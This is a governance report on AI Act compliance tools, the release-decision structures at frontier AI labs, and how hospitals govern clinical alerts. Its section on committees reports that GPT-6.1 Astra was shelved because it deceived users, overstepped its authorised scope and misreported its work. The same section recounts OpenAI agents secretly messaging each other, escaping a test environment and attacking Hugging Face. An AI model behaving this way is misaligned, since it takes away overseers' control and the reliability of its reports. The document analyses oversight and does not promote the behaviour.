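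A low score on the COMPL-AI suite is a reason to investigate, not a legal finding, because many of the Act's duties have no pass mark. A summary in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), which puts the suite at about 27 benchmarks, therefore goes too far in reporting that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act. The COMPL-AI researchers note that developers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators non-public information. The suite also has no technical test for human agency, one of the seven principles behind it. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

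Most compliance checkers don't test the model itself. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools, most of them online questionnaires. Ten covered the Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, which a tool can check mainly by asking the user what the system is for. Only four or five covered each of the duties on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Nine helped determine whether a model counted as one of the most advanced general-purpose models, but only six covered the special duties that apply to those models.

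The tools thus did best at deciding which rules apply and worst where a company has to produce evidence. Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate, but the reports often didn't distinguish missing facts from real uncertainty in the law. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the user what to do.

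Chatbots had a different problem. One first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The objection was right, but a compliance officer under pressure to launch could easily keep objecting until a tool gave the convenient answer. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on current tools may create a false sense of compliance. They did not establish a definitive legal answer for every case, so their study is better evidence of what the tools leave out than of how often the tools are wrong.

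Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, tested whether AI could find gaps in the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. They turned the requirements into a questionnaire and applied it to documents for two open-source systems, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical expenses. Three legal experts independently judged the same material.

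The researchers compared two methods. In the first method, ChatGPT read the documentation and scored each answer from 1 to 5. If the documentation was too long, the program split it into pieces and kept the highest score any piece received. This can find a requirement that appears only once, but it would overlook a later passage that contradicts it. In the second method, a tool called DoXpert retrieved the passages relevant to each question and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. ChatGPT alone performed poorly, especially on long documents. DoXpert's scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts' judgements.

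Sovrano and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models would probably do better. But even a better model cannot supply facts the company left out of its documentation or detect that a statement in it is false. The researchers propose that software look for gaps in the draft and a legal expert review the final version.

PASTA, a more recent tool (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), checks one description of an AI system against several laws at once. The user fills in a form with 23 sections on matters such as intended use, data and human oversight. A language model then compares the sections with the articles of five laws and proposals, including the AI Act and California's privacy law. To save money, the tool skips pairs that an earlier analysis found irrelevant, which cuts the number of comparisons by 55%, from 4,907 to 2,204. (The paper gives the reduction as 44.9%, which is the share that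 remains.) A full check costs about $3 and takes less than two minutes.

To test PASTA's accuracy, the researchers hired three lawyers to rate 324 pairs of form sections and legal articles from 0 to 5, for relevance and for how badly the section violated the article. PASTA's rank correlation with the lawyers' median rating was 0.761 for relevance and 0.626 for violations. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the tool and the lawyers ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The tool is far cheaper than the lawyers, who took nearly nine hours each on average at $50 an hour.

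PASTA's violation score was within one point of the lawyers' in 94% of cases, but most of these close matches involved pairs with little or no violation. A tool that gave nearly everything a zero might also do well on this measure. PASTA tended to score serious violations too low. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but for a company trying to avoid breaking the law, scoring too low is more dangerous than scoring too high.

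A separate study with 12 AI practitioners tested whether PASTA was easy to use. They took about 28 minutes to fill in the form, found the reports clear and felt confident about identifying risks under particular policies. Their confidence doesn't show that the tool is accurate, and it could do harm if the tool underrates the worst problems. Most of the systems they brought came from research projects and only one participant's came from an industry job, so the findings may not apply to a frontier developer with its own lawyers.

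The three lawyers agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.594 for violations, where 1 is perfect agreement. A tool cannot match all of them when they disagree. Matching their median rating does not settle a disputed case either, because the regulator may side with the lawyer who gave the highest or lowest rating.

Software is better suited to collecting evidence that a control was carried out. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Trust OS* that existing automation works well for controls with stable yes-or-no states, such as whether a database has encryption switched on, but less well for AI systems, whose risks depend partly on behaviour that someone has to test. Their proposal for continuous monitoring is mostly conceptual, and one author lists an email address at what appears to be a compliance-software business, but the distinction is useful even without the proposal.

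Software and people can share the work of the external evaluation control described earlier. A program can confirm that evaluators had access for twenty business days, that their report exists, and that the company published its summary by release. It can also list the evaluators' contracts with the company. A person has to decide whether those contracts make the evaluators financially dependent on the company, and whether the evaluators had the right expertise for each risk. If the company claims the exemption for similarly safe models, software can compare the benchmark scores, but specialists and lawyers have to judge the rest of the claim.

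For document checks, a company could use a tool such as PASTA as a screen, much as it uses benchmarks, and have lawyers read the sections that score badly. The published correlations are not enough to justify letting the lawyers skip the other sections. To justify that, the company needs to know what share of serious violations the tool scores as minor, and it can only find out by having lawyers read some of the sections that the tool passed.

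## Who inside the organisation decides?

After software has scored the tests and lawyers have checked the documents, the company still has to act on the results, and it needs someone responsible for each of four decisions in particular. The first is how to read an unclear obligation, such as whether an updated model qualifies for the Code of Practice's exemption for similarly safe models. The second is what score on an automated test should send a model to the experts. If the experts find a dangerous ability, the third is whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and the fourth is whether to release the model.

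These decisions draw on different knowledge, so it makes sense to give them to different people. Lawyers can interpret a statute and evaluators know what a test score means, but neither group is well placed to weigh a small chance of disaster against a product's benefits. However, an early decision can settle a later one without anybody noticing. If an evaluation manager raises the cut-off score for expert review to save money, fewer models go to the experts. The manager has then accepted a risk for the whole company, because the committee that judges acceptable risk never hears about the models below the cut-off.

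### What the Code and SB 53 require

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company that fills all four in a way that suits the risks of its models is presumed to have met Measure 8.1.

| Role | Task | Who can hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from the models | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product |
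| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it, including by assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Smaller companies can assign these roles more simply, for instance by making one board member responsible for oversight. In larger ones, the head of research can own a risk but cannot be the executive who monitors it. Signatories also promise to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team that has to borrow it from the research team may not get it until after a model launches.

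None of the four roles carries the power to veto a release. A company could fill all four and still let its chief executive release a model against the advice of everyone in them, although the Code would require the company to have found the risk acceptable.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the developer's framework to cover internal governance practices, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes, but lets the developer choose them. The law is more specific about how employees can raise concerns. Large developers must let certain employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. This covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect a product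 engineer who notices a danger.

The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), so it needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know. Every quarter, it must also send summaries of the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those whom a report implicates. Directors can therefore learn of a concern that a manager would have preferred to keep quiet. But quarterly summaries are slow for a company that releases models a few weeks apart. If an employee objects to a launch in January, the board might first read about the objection in March, when the model has been in use for two months.

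### Three lines

The Code's roles resemble the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors proposed for organisations in general. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to AI companies. The first line is the department that develops and operates a system, the second is a risk management department that checks that department's work, and the third is the internal auditors, who independently examine both departments.

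In the external evaluation control described earlier, the first line would prepare the model and give the outside evaluators access to it. The risk department would confirm that the evaluators were qualified and had their twenty business days. Some months later, internal auditors might pick five past releases and check whether the control had worked, including whether the risk department had granted exemptions too easily. The auditors should not approve releases, because they would be auditing their own decisions.

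*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that these companies need the third line, internal audit, because dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably and go undetected, and because developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. In the model, internal auditors give their assurance to the board, which makes it easier for them to criticise senior managers. The paper also concedes that an audit function adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise ineffective practices. That last condition is hard to meet because specialists still disagree about what makes a good evaluation.

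### One release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes who decides what in unusual detail. Suppose the company has trained a model that may meaningfully help novices make a known biological weapon, a capability that would put it at the framework's High threshold.

OpenAI staff run the automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as expert red-teaming. In this case, the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold.

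The staff then write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk would remain. The advisory group may recommend release or request more tests of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it may propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. That person decides whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

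The advisory group has less power than its place in this sequence might suggest. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The group has more authority early in the process. It approves the threat models and has the final say when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. If the group decides that a model is not covered, the later steps do not take place.

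OpenAI does not say who is responsible for the cut-off scores. According to a job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness develops threat models, runs evaluations and sets risk thresholds. This suggests that the part of the company that runs the evaluations also sets the scores, although "risk thresholds" could instead refer to the broader capability levels.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became a permanent oversight committee of the board in September 2024, with the power to delay a launch, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that preserved the committee's role. Not For Private Gain (2026),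 a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. The Preparedness Framework predates those commitments and mentions only the board's power to reverse a decision.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. The public text does not specify whether the Irish directors could block a European launch that the chief executive had approved, or what would happen if they disagreed with the Safety and Security Committee. The fuller framework that OpenAI keeps for the Code may settle both points.

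OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and determines which ones are needed. The advisory group, the head of preparedness and several senior executives can propose updates. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which may not mean that either has to approve them.

Changes to the Preparedness Framework instead go from the advisory group to leadership. If the group persuaded leadership to tighten the biological threshold in the framework, the legal department would have to decide whether to make the same change in the document that California can enforce. It is reasonable for lawyers to look after a legal document, but they also influence how much of the company's safety policy becomes binding.

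Outsiders can match only some of this to the Code's four roles. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board fit oversight. OpenAI's public documents do not identify the executives who own the risks or the one who monitors them. They mention legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit function. The advisory group is hard to place in the three lines because the framework does not list its members. If they include the heads of research or product, people from the first line help to check their own work.

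### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic gives more authority to one officer. Under the July 2026 version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, internal specialists assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. Since most releases fall between reports, the officer also approves relevant deployment decisions as they come up.

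Anthropic then sends the decision, the report and the comments to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Normally the board and the Trust hear about the decision after the two executives have made it.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major part in the case for going ahead. A marginal-risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. An extra check is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure would find this argument very convenient. However, the policy also lets the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret it, so the officer seems to decide whether the argument plays a major part, and therefore whether the officer's own approval is enough. The board and the Trust see the report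 either way and could object.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an unclear rule | Safety Advisory Group, on whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model; legal department, on which updates the Frontier Governance Framework needs | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Set a test's cut-off | No owner named | No owner named |
| Accept the remaining risk | Chief executive or a designate, after the advisory group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk plays a major part |
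| Release the model | Chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse the decision | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions; chief executive and officer decide on plans that follow from a Risk Report |
| Change the voluntary policy | Chief executive or a designate, after the advisory group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Trust |

As the last row shows, OpenAI's chief executive can change the Preparedness Framework unless the board steps in, while Anthropic's needs the board's approval to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. Apart from the legal department's role at OpenAI, both columns describe voluntary policies, so the officer's power to interpret Anthropic's policy does not automatically extend to SB 53.

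Anthropic staff can raise possible breaches of the policy with more than one person, including an executive who does not report to the officer. Any report about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one board member.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft published less detail in the February 2025 versions of their frameworks, which both companies have since revised. If a model reached an alert threshold, Google DeepMind required a response plan that corporate bodies had to review and approve. It gave three councils as examples, covering AGI safety, responsibility and safety, and trust and compliance (the last being Google's own), but did not specify which would decide a given case. Microsoft left the final decision to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, after staff had made the case for deployment. Microsoft also placed its framework under internal audit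 and board oversight, so unlike OpenAI it named a third line.

### What the committees have done

Written policies don't show how often people use the powers they are given. The public record of this is most complete for OpenAI, mainly because so much went wrong there in 2026.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a three-stage process. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company offers it to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance, and at each stage OpenAI judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

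OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI documents the reviews without identifying the people who conduct them, and the word "may" leaves unclear how many determinations either body sees.

The best-known decision came earlier, on 28 September, when OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's bar for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

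The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The Journal also reported that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions.

These accounts establish the decision and the reasons OpenAI gave for it, but they don't mention either committee. The Safety Advisory Group probably saw the test results, because the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. But the failures concerned the model's conduct, while the framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities. OpenAI considers conduct under the framework mainly when judging whether the safeguards on a highly capable model are good enough.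 Zvi reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, put the decision in the "normal course" category. Based on the public evidence, Jain's team could have stopped the release by itself, or the advisory group could have recommended stopping it.

There is better evidence that the Safety and Security Committee influenced earlier models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging but points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used these powers.

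The same group's account of the Hugging Face incident is less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A team at OpenAI had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

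Some of the most consequential decisions in this sequence were about whether to keep a test running, and no committee appears in the public account of them. It is not known whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track for urgent cases, but someone must first recognise that a case is urgent. A company can assign the release decision carefully and still leave the decision to stop a test to whoever is on call.

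### Advisers whom leadership can overrule

At OpenAI, the person who decides on a release also appoints the advisers and can act without them. An adviser who expects to be reappointed next year has a reason not to object too often. Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious this problem is. If leadership never overrules its advisers, it may be listening to them, or they may be recommending only what it will accept.

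One reply is that a single decider makes responsibility clear. If a committee with a veto approves a dangerous model by five votes to four, it is hard to hold anyone to account. An advisory group that had to agree first could also delay an urgent decision to withdraw a model. That would justify letting leadership restrict a model without the group's consent. It is a much weaker reason for letting leadership release one without the group's advice, and OpenAI's rule does not distinguish between restricting and releasing.

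OpenAI limits the chief executive's freedom in other ways. The company documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Overruling the group would therefore be hard to hide from staff. The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, and the two formal delays show that its committee has been willing to hold up a launch. The value of that check depends on how independent the board is.

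### Members who share the company's interests

Kolter was the only director of the OpenAI Foundation who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees, according to Not For Private Gain's September update. The restructuring agreements require a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet designated one. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a notable OpenAI customer. The group also found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff to help the committee, whose members all serve part-time. Without its own staff, a part-time committee has to rely largely on the information the company chooses to send.

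Not For Private Gain is an advocate, and a lack of public evidence of staff does not prove that there are none. The overlap between the boards is easier to verify. The agreements are meant to counter it by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This gives a director a legal reason to vote for a costly delay, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a director had also considered financial interests.

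Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding back Astra 6.1 but thinks no private company should make such a decision, because each has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market. Competitors may also behave worse than OpenAI did. On this view, a better committee would not solve the problem, and governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

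The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the idea that commercial interests always win. OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But it was a fairly easy test, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. Altman himself explained that it would not have been good for users. A committee's independence would matter more if nearly all customers loved a model that gave a few of them dangerous help with a weapon.

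Companies can reduce the conflict of interest without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The Code's ban on combining research or product leadership with risk monitoring serves the same purpose inside a company. Both measures leave the final decision with the same decision-maker but make it more likely that the decision-maker will hear from somebody who does not gain from the launch.

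### Too many reviewers

A release at OpenAI may now involve the advisory group, the Safety and Security Committee, the Irish board, and legal and compliance reviewers. In December 2025, the company also announced a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four independent evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. With so many reviewers, each could assume another has checked the difficult part.

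Having several reviewers can help because one may catch what another misses. If two committees each overlook 10% of serious problems, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the second committee trusts the first and reviews only half the cases properly, 5.5% get through. If the first committee also relaxes because it expects the second to catch its mistakes, and so overlooks 20%, the figure rises to 11%. A single committee that knew it was the only check would miss slightly fewer, at 10%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how adding a committee can do harm if the committees rely on each other and work less carefully.

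No public evidence shows that this has happened at an AI developer. In the Hugging Face case, the known failure was that staff did not recognise or escalate a warning, which is a different problem. Still, auditors have a method for addressing the risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* points to the Combined Assurance Framework, under which an organisation coordinates its internal and external reviewers instead of letting each choose its own scope.

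For a release, the company could give each body a different question. The advisory group could judge whether the safeguards work, the legal department whether the company has met its obligations in each jurisdiction, and the board committee whether the other two had the evidence they needed. Each would sign a short record of what it examined and what it accepted without checking. The Code already requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments so that the AI Office can ask for them. With these signed records, the company could see before launch if all three bodies had relied on the same test and none had examined it.

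## What do hospitals show about adopting outside protocols locally?

Hospitals faced many of these decisions long before AI developers did. Professional societies' guidelines sometimes give different advice on the same disease, and a hospital can usually choose among them. It has less freedom with the quality measures of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, because they affect how much the agency pays it. For fiscal year 2027, CMS raised payments by 2.3% for hospitals that successfully take part in its reporting programmes, according to National Law Review's *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* (2026). Each hospital also decides which rules to build into its electronic record system, where software can interrupt a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact.

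The guidelines and measures are a hospital's external standards, and a rule in its record system is a control. Researchers can count how often doctors followed the rule and how many patients died.

### Adopting, adapting or writing a new recommendation

In 2017, the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, published a procedure for deciding what to do with somebody else's guideline. The group called it GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a blend of adoption, adaptation and development. *Development, Evaluation, and impLemenTation for guideline adaptation*, a protocol for comparing such methods, lists eight steps:

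1. Form the working groups and assign roles.
2. Select the guideline topics.
3. Decide which questions in the selected guidelines matter most.
4. Apply an Evidence-to-Decision framework to each question.
5. Update the reviews of health effects and look for local data.
6. Prepare the evidence tables and complete the frameworks.
7. Write the recommendations and rate their strength.
8. Settle the final framework.

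An Evidence-to-Decision framework is a structured record of the judgements behind a recommendation, such as how large the benefits are and whether the treatment is affordable. A local panel checks whether the original guideline's judgements still apply. The *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, which concern respiratory disease in cattle, explain when to choose each option. The last column of the table lists comparable choices for an AI developer.

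| Choice | When a panel makes it | What a developer might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | The original judgements hold locally | Follow NIST's advice to consider publishing results for individual questions |
| Adapt | Local risk, cost, feasibility, acceptability, equity or values differ | Publish those results, but withhold questions that could help someone build a weapon |
| Write a new recommendation | No suitable source exists | Require an outside test before staff use a model internally |

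Two panels can accept the same evidence and reach opposite recommendations because their local patients face different risks. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from an infection by a quarter and causes a serious side effect in one patient out of 100. Where 20 out of 100 untreated patients die, treating 200 patients saves ten lives and causes two serious side effects. Where only two out of 100 die, treating 200 patients saves one life and causes the same number of side effects. The ENOVAT guidelines therefore give absolute effects, so that users can apply their own thresholds, and recommend that panels document each change and the reason for it.

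A panel that already knows the original recommendation may simply agree with it. *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, a project for the Eastern Mediterranean, guarded against this by withholding the American recommendations from panelists until they had finalised their own. The panel also downgraded the evidence for three recommendations from low to very low because it judged the estimates less precise than the American authors had. An AI company could similarly ask its evaluators how much time they need, and only then tell them that the Code of Practice recommends twenty business days.

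The full procedure takes a lot of work, so some teams shorten it. *Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines and Primary Care Referral Pathways* describes a Pakistani project on ear, nose and throat conditions that sent a recommendation to the expert panel only if its content had to change, not if the team was simply adding supporting information. This saves time, but whoever classifies a change as minor also decides that the experts will not see it.

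A team in the Philippines found the procedure feasible with scarce resources. In *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations*, the team reports that the panel decided more consistently and could see where local conditions required changes. The team was assessing its own work, and research on whether the framework is acceptable, appropriate and feasible in the Philippines was still under way.

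Some older methods begin by comparing several guidelines. *The advantages and limitations of guideline adaptation frameworks* explains that they score each one with a tool called AGREE, which covers rigour and conflicts of interest, among other things. A developer could usefully assess voluntary AI guidance on the same criteria, since CSIS found that a small group of people and companies had influenced most of the frontier rules.

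Hospitals cannot use these methods to change a Medicare measure. A hospital that carefully documents its disagreement can still lose money. Likewise, an AI developer cannot change Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline, so it can use these methods to adapt guidance but not statutes.

### Who approves an alert and who removes it

Once a hospital has chosen a recommendation, someone has to decide whether software should enforce it. Clinical decision support is software that advises clinicians on a patient's care, and alerts are its most familiar form.

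Wright, Sittig and colleagues (2011), in *Governance for clinical decision support*, studied five American organisations, including academic hospitals, community hospitals and outpatient practices. They visited three and sent questionnaires to all five. Some of the organisations governed decision support through existing committees or a single approver, while others created new committees. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2012), in *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management*, reported on visits to two community hospitals and five clinic organisations. The paper described layers of committees from several professions, which had to set priorities under pressure from outside measures and their own organisations.

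How a hospital divides the work may matter less than whether somebody does each job. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2014), in *A qualitative study of the activities performed by people involved*, found the same 18 activities at every site they studied, although the sites divided them into roles differently. The researchers call these activities critical to success, but they studied only sites that were strong in decision support, and weaker hospitals might do the same 18 things.

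These committees usually have broad membership. The alert group described in Cleveland Clinic's *Fighting alert fatigue to improve patient safety and standardization of care* includes physicians, trainees, nurses, pharmacists and researchers. One of its first jobs was to standardise how staff request new alerts. In an Australian study, *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline*, staff wanted committees to check every request against an outside guideline on alert design. One staff member suggested that people describe the problem in their request instead of asking for an alert, so that the committee could consider other solutions.

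The most detailed recent account comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people there for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Fifteen were clinicians who receive alerts, and the other seven helped to design, approve or maintain the alerts.

A request for a new alert goes first to the information systems group, which considers it with the relevant specialty committees and the staff it would affect. Before switching an alert on, the team often runs it in "silent mode" for a few weeks. The software records when the alert would have appeared without showing it to clinicians. If the alert would fire far too often, the team can find out before it annoys clinicians.

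Removing an alert is much harder. Every month, the information systems team reviews alerts that clinicians accept about 1% of the time or less, and takes some of them back to the committees that approved them. These committees are often reluctant to drop something they asked for. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires zero to two a month. If a hospital had 2,000 alerts, removing 5% of them at two a month would take more than four years.

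Outside rules contribute to the build-up of alerts. One committee member said colleagues feared that without an alert, someone would miss a step and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, would cite the hospital. An alert is also cheaper than fixing the underlying process. For example, the hospital used alerts to enforce a requirement to check patients' medication lists instead of hiring and training pharmacy technicians to help.

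Administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, while clinicians wanted it to improve care. An AI company could make the administrators' mistake by counting a control as successful because every obligation leads to a record.

Khan and Schnipper studied one hospital, and few of the clinicians they invited agreed to take part, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Still, an AI company could easily face the same problem of asking a committee to remove its own rule if the safety group that approved a test later has to decide whether the test is still useful.

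Other hospitals have changed who has to act. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a system in which anyone who proposes an alert reports back on it within three months, and staff screen for malfunctioning alerts every quarter. One alert they found fired when physicians began checking a patient's medication before the pharmacists had finished their part. NYU Langone Health used to review alerts only when somebody thought of it. According to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*, it now keeps an inventory from which leaders can send an alert's owner an automatic review request. The owner must then document the review, which the committee can track.

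### What happens when clinicians get too many alerts

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of these alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025) and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to go ahead. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides were inappropriate, depending on the study, so the override rate alone is a very poor measure of safety. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

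Clinicians do respond differently to different kinds of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at a specialist hospital, reports how often the system stopped a prescription it had flagged:

| Alert level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
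| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The overall rate of 33% isn't representative of any of the three levels. A mandatory alert leaves the prescriber little choice, so the result at that level partly reflects the system's design and doesn't show that all those prescriptions were dangerous. The result for reminders is more informative. They failed almost completely, with more than 50,000 reminders changing about 500 prescriptions.

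An AI developer whose automated tests flag many models could sort the flags in a similar way. Some would block a release until a named person signed off, others would need a written answer, and the rest would go into a log that nobody has to read immediately. The hospital's figures suggest that the developer shouldn't rely on anyone acting on the logged flags.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center instead tried removing and repairing alerts. In 2020, its Clickbusters programme invited volunteers to review them, with points, prizes and a trophy for the winners. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, reports that when the programme began, 419 alerts were firing 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

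Volunteers picked an alert and examined its logic, its acceptance rate, comments from people who had overridden it and the medical evidence behind it. They then discussed possible changes with the clinicians and managers concerned. The programme's sponsors decided on the proposals or passed them to the relevant clinical committee. Some volunteers finished in two hours, while others spent 20 or more.

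In two rounds of about three months each, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 alone. Weekly alert firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, after an adjustment for changes in alerts the volunteers hadn't touched. One unnecessary alert about chronic care accounted for 57% of the reduction (40,813 firings). The volunteer who found it was a primary care physician who lacked the training in building alerts that most of the others had.

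McCoy and colleagues' count of 71,227 includes firings that clinicians could ignore without clicking. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) describes them all as interruptive alerts, which cannot be right because only 42,982 interruptive alerts were firing each week before the programme began.

Vanderbilt removed ten alerts in about six months, which is no faster than Brigham and Women's in its best months, but Vanderbilt had far fewer alerts and repaired another 42. The volunteers who reviewed the alerts also had no particular reason to defend them. An AI company could likewise ask evaluators from another team to decide whether an old test is still worth keeping, starting with the tests that produce the most flags.

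Software can help hospitals find changes to make to their alert rules. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, researchers at Vanderbilt used machine learning to suggest changes, which experts then checked. The approved changes could have eliminated 9.3% of alerts, although human reviewers had already found some of those changes.

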